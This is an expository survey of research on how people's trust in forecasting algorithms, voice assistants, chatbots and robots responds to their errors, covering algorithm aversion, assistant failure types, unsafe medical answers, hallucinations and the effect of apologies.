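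Participants in the 2015 experiments correctly believed that the model would not learn, since it was a fixed formula, but they were wrong to expect much improvement from themselves. The 206 participants who saw both their own and the model's results missed by 29.1 percentiles in the 15 practice rounds and by 28.6 in the ten that followed. Telling users that an algorithm learns can correct a false belief if the algorithm does improve, but if it is fixed, the label would only create unwarranted trust.

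### A forecast people could adjust

The all-or-nothing bet did not let participants keep the model and still act on their doubts about a particular forecast. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and learned beforehand that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the laboratory, 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

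People were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce a typical error of 17.5 percentiles. Participants did not use the full adjustment they were allowed, and those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by 1.3 on average.

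People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who had to use them unchanged or not at all, because more of them used the model. A third experiment, with 818 people and two rounds of forecasts, suggests that the adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than the model's own. They should have been more accurate if the option to adjust had also helped people see which forecasts were wrong. In the second round, people who chose to adjust by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who left the model alone missed by 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who chose to adjust without limit missed by 20.3, and those who relied only on themselves missed by 24.5. Participants picked their own methods in this round, so different kinds of people may have picked different ones. But the researchers assigned the methods in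 the first round, and unlimited adjustment was also less accurate than leaving the model alone in that round.

So the remedy improved acceptance rather than calibration, since it raised reliance without clearly reducing what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Another result supports this reading. The researchers offered some people a past participant's forecasts instead of a model's and described both sources as equally accurate. The option to adjust the forecasts raised the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%. The option seems to make people more willing to commit to any imperfect source, and perhaps to a bad one too. None of these experiments offered a model that forecast worse than its users, so they do not show whether people would have rejected one.

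Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people and a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The option to adjust a forecast by up to 50 bicycles again increased use of the model. Some participants also saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected its predictions, but this had no significant effect on whether they chose it. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that users can spot and correct the model's shortcomings. Some may well have done so, but with only 20 forecasts each, a number of people who made small random changes would also have beaten it by luck.

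Other remedies have had modest effects. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found an overall effect size of 0.23 for interventions against algorithm aversion. This figure combines different kinds of interventions, and reduced aversion can simply mean that people accept more of an algorithm's output.

### People who preferred an algorithm's advice

By the late 2010s, many researchers took algorithm aversion to be a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested this by giving people identical advice and changing only the label on it. Participants made an estimate, saw advice attributed to an algorithm or to other people, and then made a final estimate. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved:

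$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

A weight on advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. At those averages, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and to 149 with other people's.

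The preference also appeared in forecasts of pop songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction results, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice. In a further experiment, national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and they forecast less accurately than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm.

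"Appreciation" here means preferring algorithms to other advisers, which people can do while still relying on algorithms too little. In another experiment, 671 people received advice described as coming either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. The best weights were about 0.5 for the single person's advice and about 1 for the algorithm's, but participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but fell further short of the best weight for the algorithm.

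The distinction matters for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. Cadets rejected correct advice from a decision aid at a rate of 44.4%, and the public at 45.1%. Both groups did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study calls such rejections algorithm aversion, but they are under-reliance in the broader sense. People also discount advice from other humans, so a rejection rate for an algorithm alone does not show that they would have listened to a person.

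### When people prefer the model

Whether people had seen the algorithm err explains most of the apparent conflict between findings of aversion and appreciation. Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, and participants in the 2015 experiment who received no such feedback did not avoid the model either. Since that experiment assigned the feedback at random, this is strong evidence that seeing the model's record made the difference. Seeing errors does not explain every result, however. In the follow-up, only 32% of the laboratory participants chose the unchangeable model, although they had merely read its average error. In older work by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues cite, people kept preferring a computer system's arguments even after seeing it err.

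People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose estimate is the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone's results. In that version, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Overconfidence can therefore look like distrust of machines. It cannot explain the effect of seeing errors, because the 2015 participants also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

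Whether a task seems objective only partly explains whether people rely on an algorithm. People abandoned the model after seeing it err on admissions and airline forecasts, which have definite right answers. They preferred an algorithm's advice about romantic attraction, which seems highly subjective, but they were predicting somebody else's taste. In other studies, people choosing books, films and jokes for themselves relied on friends more than on recommender systems.

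In a meta-analysis announced by MIT Sloan (2025), Lu, Qin and colleagues propose a more specific version of this idea, that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for the decision to be personalized. The analysis covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. When both conditions held, people preferred AI, with an average *d* of 0.27 (*d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). Otherwise they tended to prefer humans. If this explanation is right, a visible error could turn appreciation into aversion by making the AI seem less capable. The 2015 results fit it only partly, since many people bet against a model they still thought was the better forecaster.

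Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (*d* = −0.21). If responses follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than one to the alternative about 44% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. They report in their online repository that the effects shrink as studies become more realistic. Only 67 of the 440 effects concern behaviour, so the average reflects attitudes more than reliance.

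An average near zero can also hide firm, opposite preferences. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when simply choosing between a human and an algorithm. Learning something about the algorithm moved many of them toward it but left many others' preferences unchanged. Neither average isolates what happens after an error, when the 2015 experiments found the sharpest change.

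### The cost of leaving a better forecaster

In the first admissions experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. In the larger airline experiment, the figures were 49 and 30 cents. Some people would have chosen their own forecasts even without seeing the model's record, so only part of this difference comes from their reaction to it. If seeing both forecasters lowered use of the model by 40 percentage points, and each switch from the model to a participant's own forecasts added 4.5 percentiles of error, then the whole group's forecasts became worse by about 1.8 percentiles, or 8% of the model's average error. The same calculation for the airline task gives 0.6 ranks, or 14%.

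The participants had no better alternative to the model and no way to tell which of its forecasts were wrong. Either would have justified relying on it less. The model erred mostly because it was predicting uncertain outcomes from a few facts, and the forecasters people turned to instead made larger errors. Participants would have done better to forgive the model's errors in both senses, by continuing to use it and by relying on it as much as before.

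## Voice assistants at home: which failures users forgive

The people who gave up on the forecasting model were judging it on a single task. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant plays music, sets timers, sends messages and answers questions, so users can stop trusting it with one of these tasks and keep using it for the others. It can also fail in more ways than the forecasting model could. It may not wake when called, mishear a name, or give the wrong closing time for a restaurant.

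Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues studied how voice assistant failures affect users' trust and what users do afterwards (*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, 2023). They collected 199 failures from 107 people who used an assistant at least weekly, interviewed 12 users, and surveyed 268 people about some of the failures.

### Twelve ways to fail

Baughan and colleagues sorted the failures by the stage at which a request went wrong. The assistant has to detect that someone is addressing it, usually from a wake word such as "Alexa" (attention), capture the words (perception), work out what the person wants (understanding), and answer or act (response). The scheme comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's model of how people in conversation reach a shared understanding, which other researchers had already adapted to software.

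Each survey participant read 12 short scenarios, one for each source of failure, and imagined that an assistant they had used before had made the mistake. After each scenario they rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the assistant can generally respond accurately to commands (ability), that it is designed to satisfy those commands (benevolence), and that it will not harm its user (integrity). People base their trust in one another on these same qualities, which were reworded here for a device.

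| Stage | Failure | Example | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Failure to wake | No reaction to a request for a ten-minute timer | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Attention | Accidental activation | Wakes during a work call with a colleague named Sherry | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Attention | Late activation | Takes so long to show a route that the driver asks again | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Perception | Background noise | Cannot make out a question over children and a barking dog | 49.2 | 57.9 |
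| Perception | Listening too long | Keeps listening until the user turns off the lights by hand | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Perception | Cutting the user off | Multiplies only three of the four numbers | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| Perception | Mishearing | Gives the weather for Marietta, Georgia, not Murrieta, California | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Understanding | Ambiguity | Asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker, gives the founding date of the whisky firm | 62.6 | 67.9 |
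| Understanding | Misunderstanding | Plays scary sounds in place of the theme from *Halloween* | 42.4 | 52.9 |
| Understanding | No understanding | Rejects a "wake up the twins" routine that used to work | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Response | No action | Lights up at a question about a film, then switches off | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Response | Wrong answer or action | Gives 1 a.m. as the closing time of a restaurant that shut at 11:30 p.m. | 44.0 | 54.3 |

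The examples come from the collection. Each average covers five examples of the failure, of which every participant saw one at random.

Users cannot see where inside an assistant a request went wrong, so the researchers had to guess to some extent when sorting users' descriptions of failures. In their last joint session, two of them agreed on how to sort 70% of the descriptions. People at home face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to repeat a request, which may help if the assistant misheard it but will not if the assistant cannot do the task.

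### What people forgive, and why

Ambiguous requests did the least damage, leaving ability at 62.6. The assistant accurately answered a question the user had not meant to ask, and users tended to blame their own wording. That seems fair up to a point, though a better assistant might have known that someone who asks about Johnny Walker while watching a fight probably doesn't mean the whisky. But the error is weak evidence of whether the assistant gets its facts right, and a clearer question will usually fix it.

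Accidental activation came next, at 57.9. It annoyed people but didn't stop them from doing what they were trying to do. One interviewee called it irritating but funny, because the assistant was slow to respond when called yet responded quickly when nobody had called it. Another said it would make them angry during work. Annoyance evidently doesn't predict distrust well, at least for this kind of failure.

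People rated the assistant's ability lowest after failures that wasted their time. Ability ratings were 38.5 when it listened too long and 41.2 when it failed to wake. Baughan and colleagues also compared each failure with wrong answers in a regression on the logarithm of the ratings. When the assistant listened too long, ratings were about 12% lower for ability (coefficient −0.13) and 18% lower for benevolence (−0.193) than after a wrong answer. When it failed to wake, they were about 10% lower for ability (−0.10) and 20% lower for benevolence (−0.228).

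Users judged the less harmful failure more harshly. When the lights stay on, the user knows at once and loses a few seconds, but the person who heard the wrong closing time found out only after driving to the restaurant. The ratings still make some sense, because the survey asked about commands in general. An assistant that does not wake cannot carry out any command, whereas a wrong closing time may point to a problem only with restaurant hours. People may also expect waking up to be easy for a device, and errors on easy tasks reduce trust more, as in the target-detection experiments.

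The danger of wrong answers did show up in the integrity ratings. Participants rated integrity at 53.6 after wrong answers, the lowest of all 12 failures, compared with 61.8 after failure to wake. Baughan and colleagues describe integrity as adherence to ethical standards, but the statement participants rated was about harm. They had good reason to rate it lower after a wrong answer, which, unlike silence, can send someone to a closed restaurant.

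Baughan and colleagues suggest that developers use these results to decide which failures to repair first, for instance through acknowledgements and apologies, which the next section examines. That would be a good way to raise trust. Calibrating trust would require a different order, because users can see when an assistant has not activated, while a wrong answer can mislead them until something else reveals the error.

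The ratings have several weaknesses. Participants did not rate their trust before the failure, so we can't tell whether 62.6 is a drop, and "forgiven" can only mean "rated higher than after other failures". The failures were hypothetical, and the scenario made clear that something had gone wrong, which a user at home may never discover. Some of the differences may come from the particular examples used, especially for listening too long, because the collection contained only seven cases of it. The participants were also regular users, who probably forgive more than people who have stopped using their assistant. People also remember failures selectively. None of the 12 interviewees mentioned a failure to wake, although it was the second most common failure in the collection and had the second-lowest ability rating in the survey.

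### Errors that happened to people using Siri

Zhang and Lee (2024), in *Sorry, I Don't Understand …*, studied errors that people encountered themselves, none of them planted by the researchers. Between October 2018 and April 2019, 163 students each made 15 requests to Siri, wrote down every answer, and then completed a 25-item trust questionnaire. About half asked practical questions, and the other half made small talk. Siri got 109 of its 1,196 practical answers wrong.

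Most of these errors (70) were relevant but wrong answers. The researchers' example is a reply of $98.60 to a question about a 20% tip on $437, when the correct answer is $87.40. Another 16 were irrelevant replies, and in 23 cases Siri failed to process the request.

Students who met more errors trusted Siri less, with a correlation of −0.33 after adjusting for their experience with it. When Zhang and Lee looked at each type of error separately, only answers that were relevant but wrong were associated with lower trust (−0.27, *p* = 0.05). They suggest that students blamed themselves or background noise when Siri failed to understand them. This would fit the leniency toward ambiguous requests in the survey, but the 82 students met so few of the other errors that the study could easily have missed their effect. Zhang and Lee also didn't control which errors students met, so the result is only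 a correlation.

The survey found no such contrast between wrong answers and silence. The ability score was 44.0 after a wrong answer and 43.2 when the assistant did nothing. The survey and laboratory results may differ because of the circumstances. A student in a laboratory loses nothing by asking again, but one of the interviewees was rolling out cookies when the assistant failed to send a reply, and had to go to the phone and type the message with dough on their hands.

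Of the two groups of students, the one that encountered more errors trusted Siri more. Siri erred in 9.1% of practical answers and 0.7% of small talk, but trust averaged 80.5 out of 125 after practical questions and 73.4 after small talk. Accuracy matters little when someone asks for a joke, so the students were probably rating usefulness as much as correctness.

### Dropping a task and coming back to it

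The interviews are more informative than the ratings about what users do after a failure. One person said that when the assistant picks the wrong name from their contacts, they dial by hand the next few times. Later, perhaps walking to the car with keys in one hand, they think "let me try this again". Others stopped using the assistant for the part of a task that had gone wrong, but kept using it for the rest. Someone who had failed to find a particular sweater kept shopping by voice, but for groceries. Someone whose assistant had trouble with the name of the duo 100 gecs still thought it a very good music player, and became wary only when asking for musicians with difficult names.

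These people forgave the assistant in that they kept using it, but for a time they did not rely on it as before for the task that had failed. Lee and See call this high functional specificity, and it is usually good calibration.

Trust also varied with the stakes. After reading about the failures, survey participants rated how much they would trust the assistant with three tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a coworker and 1.56 for transferring money. Perceived ability was the best predictor for all three. The belief that the assistant would do no harm was a stronger predictor than its perceived benevolence for transferring money, but a weaker one for playing a song. Without earlier ratings, however, these figures cannot show whether the failures made anyone more reluctant to transfer money or whether participants had never wanted to do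 it by voice.

Baughan and colleagues found that people rebuild their trust through simple tasks, such as playing music, before they go back to harder ones. But twenty songs played without a mistake are weak evidence that the assistant will place a phone call correctly, even though they improve its overall record. Users can test this directly with little effort by trying another call, since a wrong name is obvious. Trying again now and then is also the only way to find out that an update has fixed the problem.

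Earlier users seem to have returned less often after a failure. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana in the winter of 2014–15. Most used their assistant daily, but mainly to check the weather and set reminders. Baughan and colleagues cite this study as part of the evidence that people go back to simple tasks after repeated failures. They contrast it with their own interviews, in which many users thought their assistants were accurate enough to deserve another chance. Assistants had improved in the years between, so it would make sense to return sooner.

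The people in the earlier study had narrowed their wording as well as their tasks. All of them had learned to use fewer words. They kept only the keywords, avoided colloquial phrases, spoke more slowly, and in some cases changed their accent. Many began with a natural question, such as whether to take an umbrella, and shortened it until the assistant responded. One described the method as "rinse and repeat as necessary until it works out what I mean". This only requires patience when someone wants a weather forecast, but it is more harmful when the omitted words affect the answer.

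### A month of recordings from fifteen homes

Few people remember a timer that did not start, so interviews can miss such failures. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, recorded failures as they happened. They placed small Alexa speakers in 15 homes for four weeks, with 19 participants aged 66 to 94. A separate recorder started whenever Alexa's light came on and stopped ten seconds after the light went out, so it also captured what people said to or about the device after it had finished. The recordings predate March 2024, when the researchers released a first version of the paper.

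Of 2,552 requests, 632 went wrong, or about one in four. Users caused 72 of these errors, mostly by saying "Alexis" instead of "Alexa", and speech recognition caused another 154. In the other 406 cases, Alexa had captured the words correctly. In 204 cases, the largest group, the response did not match what the person wanted.

The error rate stayed between 20% and 30% every week, and people got no better at recovering from errors. Many failures persisted because participants often answered a ringing reminder with "Thank you" or "I got it", which Alexa did not recognise as a command to stop. These attempts accounted for 69 of the 88 failed requests involving reminders. One woman told Alexa twice that she had taken her medicine and then tried "Cancel medicine", before "Cancel the alert" silenced the reminder.

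This seems to contradict the earlier interviews, in which everyone had learned how to talk to their assistant. Age may be one reason for the difference. Another is that Luger and Sellen recruited regular users, and people who never learned the right phrases would probably have given up by then.

Participants showed that they had noticed about 80% of the breakdowns, usually by trying again. They eventually solved 160 of 346 problems, counting a failed request and its failed retries as one problem. The first retry worked 45% of the time and the second only 30%. An immediate retry fixed 35% of transcription errors but only 11% of the cases where Alexa had replied that it didn't know how to help. Simple repetition was nevertheless by far the most common strategy. Users would have saved a good deal of effort if they could have told a mishearing from a missing function.

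They were also good-humoured about the errors. Mahmood and colleagues heard a spoken reaction to only 87 of them. People said "no" 27 times and made 10 negative comments (one man called Alexa "a circular idiot"), but they also laughed 14 times and thanked Alexa six times. At the end of the study, the households could keep the speaker or take its price, $50, and 12 of the 15 kept it. They had forgiven Alexa in the sense that they wanted to go on using it. The study did not measure trust, so it does not show how much they believed Alexa's answers.

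In the recordings, timers worked 90% of the time, weather requests 83% and music 79%. Alexa successfully handled only 57% of general questions, and 24 of the 43 health questions failed. People who become frustrated and use their assistant only for timers, weather and songs are therefore relying on it where it is most competent, so their trust is roughly well calibrated.

### Acting on medical answers

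Most of the failures so far left users without what they had asked for, but in an experiment from the winter of 2017–18, many users got an answer that left them worse off. For *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 people written medical situations and had them consult Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words. One typical task was finding a headache remedy for someone with asthma and a nut allergy who was taking a blood thinner. Participants could try as often as they liked for up to five minutes, and then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist judged the worst harm that could result from those actions.

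Participants chose a course of action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of these actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, and 27 (16%) could have caused death. The three assistants differed greatly.

| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 136 | 129 | 129 |
| Tasks in which the participant chose an action | 11 | 57 | 100 |
| Potentially harmful actions | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| Median trust, from 1 to 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

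People trusted Siri most, and it led to the most potential harm. It also helped most often. Participants reached a harmless decision in 73 of 129 tasks with Siri (57%), compared with 29% for Google Assistant and 7% for Alexa. They ranked the assistants correctly but trusted Siri far too much, giving it a median trust rating of 6 out of 7 when 27 of the 100 actions they chose after consulting it could have hurt someone. Alexa frustrated nearly everyone but did little harm, because people rarely got anything from it that they could act on.

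In the interviews, participants explained that Siri displayed a transcript of their question and offered links to several websites. One man trusted it because "It clearly understood everything I was saying". He treated accurate speech recognition as evidence that he could trust the response, but a correct transcript doesn't show whether the answer is safe.

Participants sometimes relied on a response even when the assistant had obviously misunderstood them. One participant told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean that they could drink until ten, although combining opioids and alcohol can be fatal.

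Shortening a request works well for questions about the weather. In medical questions it also contributed to harm, because it removed facts needed for a safe answer. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. In four, the participant began with a complete and correct question, the assistant failed, and the participant then left out details until it produced an answer. One person first described a man who had clutched his chest and fallen. When Siri garbled this, the person asked what to do "if a guy falls down" and got an answer about falls. In four other cases, people split the problem into separate questions. One asked Alexa to define ginseng and then Coumadin, a blood thinner, and decided from the answers that it was safe to take them together. In the most common pattern, with nine cases, the question lacked important details from the start, and the answer was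 correct only for the question as asked.

The results show what can happen but are less useful for estimating how often it does. The researchers deliberately wrote tasks that were too hard for the assistants, the judges assumed the worst outcome, and nobody actually swallowed anything. Only eight of the 54 participants used an assistant regularly. But the assistants' health answers were also often poor in simpler tests. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* lists studies in which assistants gave incorrect information between 8% and 86% of the time, on subjects from vaccines to first aid.

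### Assistants built on language models

Amazon, Google and Apple have since turned to large language models for Alexa+, Gemini for Home and a new Siri. The experiments above tested only the older generation of assistants, and there is good reason to expect the pattern of failures to change. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed an adult with Down syndrome who used an ordinary Alexa at home for nine months. It traces many breakdowns to Alexa's dependence on particular wordings and its inability to keep track of a conversation, and suggests that language models could help with both.

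For the last two weeks of their study, Mahmood and colleagues offered participants an add-on that passed questions to ChatGPT (based on GPT-3.5). Only four households tried it, mostly on the first day, because it took an extra step to open. Of 64 exchanges, 31% went wrong, compared with 43% of ordinary questions to Alexa. Most of the errors with the add-on came from Alexa's speech recognition or from trouble exiting the add-on. When Alexa cut off a woman while she was asking why she should keep her bedroom dark, ChatGPT still handled the question.

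However, the researchers were studying breakdowns in conversation, and none of their error categories covered relevant but false answers. Fluent but mistaken advice about sleep would have counted as a success. The lower error rate is therefore good evidence that the conversation went better, but it is no evidence that the information was more accurate.

Voice assistants still fail in ways users can hear. In October 2026, the Hungarian news report *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát* (PCWPlus) described Alexa+ repeating the syllable "la" for minutes in some homes. Amazon confirmed the fault, said it affected a small number of users, and had begun to release a fix. *Common problems with Amazon Alexa and how to fix them* (McClure, 2026) offers remedies for an Alexa that misunderstands, talks too much or behaves erratically. Such reports show what kinds of failure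 still occur but not how often.

A more worrying complaint for Amazon is that the new assistant may be worse at simple tasks. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg says he switched Alexa+ off after a week. He had used the old Alexa for years for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio, and found that Amazon had made it smarter but spoiled what used to work. This is only one person's experience, but if it is at all typical, the upgrade has made Alexa worse at the tasks through which Baughan and colleagues' interviewees regained their trust. A timer that works nine times in ten is useful because its owner knows what to expect. People also leave assistants for reasons other than errors. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) lists privacy and advertising alongside performance, so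 people who switch off a speaker have not always lost trust in it.

It is still unclear whether these products' errors have shifted from audible failures to plausible wrong answers. Finding out would require recording ordinary requests, as Mahmood and colleagues did, and then checking whether the answers were true. A simple example shows why such a shift would matter. Suppose an older assistant answers 57 of 100 questions correctly and fails on the other 43 in ways that the user notices at once. A new one answers 85 correctly, fails noticeably on three, and gives a plausible wrong answer to 12. The new assistant is better, but its users may act on 12 false answers, whereas users of the old one would act on none. If users judge the new assistant by the failures they notice, they will think it is right 97% of the time, but only 85 of the 97 answers that seem right are right, or just under 88%.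 When an undetected error is ten times as bad as the trouble of checking, checking is worthwhile whenever accuracy is below 90%, so these users should check but will see no reason to.

A voice may add to the problem. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), people rated a language model's information as more accurate when they heard it as well as read it than when they only read it. Smart speaker users often have no text or links to look at, so they need another device to check an answer.

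In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 192 people in German-speaking countries described how catching a language model inventing things had affected their trust. They had adjusted it to the context, much as users of older assistants dropped one task and kept the rest. But participants could describe only the inventions they had noticed, and many people do not look for them. The same study cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on the output of language models without verifying it. Unlike an assistant's failure to wake, a wrong answer that nobody notices gives the user no reason to be careful the next time. Later experiments with chatbots examine this problem directly.

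## Apologies and human-like manners: whether they restore trust

After an error, designers often try to regain users' trust by having the system apologise, explain what happened or behave more like a person. These measures don't make the system more competent. Any trust they restore comes from goodwill or from what users learn about the error, and goodwill is a poor guide to whether the next answer will be right.

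### Five assistants with the same fault

In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022) tested apologies on 37 people who ordered items online through five simulated voice assistants. Participants thought different teams had built the assistants, but all five performed identically. Each got one item in five wrong by confusing two meanings of a word, such as a hair bow and an archery bow. When the participant reported the mistake, the assistant found the right item on the next attempt. One assistant then moved on without apologising. The other four apologised either seriously or jokingly, and either accepted the blame or put it on the engineering team.

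Participants rated the assistant that apologised seriously and accepted the blame at 4.22 out of 5 for intelligence, compared with 3.61 to 3.78 for the other three that apologised. They also found it more likeable than the assistant that did not apologise (4.26 against 3.81), but the two did not differ significantly in perceived intelligence, in satisfaction with how they had handled the error, or in participants' willingness to use them again. People were less willing to use the assistant that apologised seriously but blamed its engineers (3.24) than the one that did not apologise (3.81).

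Mahmood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more capable if it identified its mistake and said it would correct it, but more likeable if it simply apologised.

The shopping experiment cannot show that accepting blame itself helped, because both apologies that accepted it also told users that the assistant has trouble with words that sound alike. The apologies that blamed the engineers mentioned only a faulty update the night before. Users who know about the sound-alike words can check their next order for items such as a bow or a bat, but those told only about the update may expect the problem to be gone by the next day.

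### When the errors continue

A single, promptly corrected mistake is an easy test of whether an apology restores trust. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained the mistake or promised to do better. The University of Michigan's press release *Robot* reports 240 participants and three mistakes.

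None of the four strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well, but not its perceived ability or integrity. Denials consistently did worst. Esterwood concludes in the press release that researchers need to develop better repair strategies. For calibration, however, the failure to restore perceived ability looks more like a success. The robot had made three mistakes, so participants would have been overestimating its ability if an apology had returned their rating to the starting level.

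Esterwood also advises that robots should master a new task before trying to regain trust, which seems right. It is harder to accept Robert's suggestion that the experiment may reveal a limit beyond which trust cannot fully return. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had time to recover before the next one. In Guo and Yang's model, trust returns through a run of successes, and the participants may not have seen enough successes in a row.

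Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, varied how much a robot's apology revealed. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, fitting flat pieces together to make a shape. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. It then either continued without comment, apologised because "something might have gone wrong" and invited the person to fix it, or named the fault and apologised. When it named a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake itself.

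Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after a faultless first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece, both vague and specific apologies led to clearly higher trust than silence. The specific apology came with a correction but did no significantly better than the vague one. When the robot had frozen, neither apology had a significant effect, perhaps because there was nothing left to fix.

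The vague apology had some use, since it prompted people to look for a problem. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest advantage of the specific apology. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which detailed explanations were more effective than generic acknowledgements. But if a vague apology restores almost as much trust as a specific one, a designer who measures only trust has little reason to provide the specific one.

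Promises to improve are riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise raised trust more than an explanation did. In another they cite, by Nesset and colleagues, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure at all. A promise is in effect a forecast of the robot's competence, so it should reduce trust if it proves false.

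### Whom a chatbot should blame

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to compare apologies for three chatbot errors. The chatbot gives a fictional user career advice based on gender stereotypes, a reference to an article that doesn't exist, or the time of a booking in the wrong time zone. Participants saw apologies in pairs and chose between them. Each apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the cause, or an expression of sympathy for the trouble caused. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured sympathy after the biased advice and had no clear preference after the invented reference.

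Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after either of the other errors. This makes sense because a time-zone error suggests a narrow weakness, whereas an invented reference casts doubt on everything the chatbot cites. Yet the three errors did not differ significantly on a scale that combined anger with the intention to stop using the chatbot, so how upset people were was a poor indication of how far they would trust its next answer.

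The chatbot explained that it had invented the reference because it generates responses from patterns in its training data without verifying them. It then gave Alice another reference, and she thanked it and agreed that the reference sounded right. The new reference was genuine because Ashktorab and colleagues studied only successful repairs. In ordinary use, though, the second reference could also be invented, and Alice would be accepting it even though the chatbot had just given her a reason to check it.

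Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot can apologise. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots only echo what people say and lack the linguistic and moral agency that an apology requires. One mark of a serious apology is a commitment to do better, but apologising in a chat does not retrain the model. Ashktorab and colleagues reply that, for their purposes, the words need only count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. Calibration depends on whether the explanation is true, and even a printed warning label, which no one takes for a sincere apology, can be true.

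Preferences don't show whether people will follow the system's advice again. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, describes two experiments, published in *AI & Society* in 2026, that tested this more directly. Participants estimated weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert, much as in the experiments of Logg and colleagues. After some accurate estimates, the adviser made a large error and then offered no apology, a simple one, or one that gave a cause. When the adviser erred and apologised, the weight people put on its advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. For advice 20 pounds from someone's own guess, that means moving nine pounds less toward the AI's advice than before the error, and about seven pounds less toward the human's.

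A simple apology did not significantly restore reliance on the AI. Giving a cause helped when people were estimating weight, particularly if the cause lay outside the AI. In the apology that blamed the AI, the cause was image features that the tool did not yet support, while in the one that blamed an outside cause, it was a lack of similar images in the AI's input. Both gave users nearly the same warning to be careful with similar pictures, so the extra reliance probably came from the framing. Whether that reliance was justified depends on whether the next picture resembled the one the AI had got wrong.

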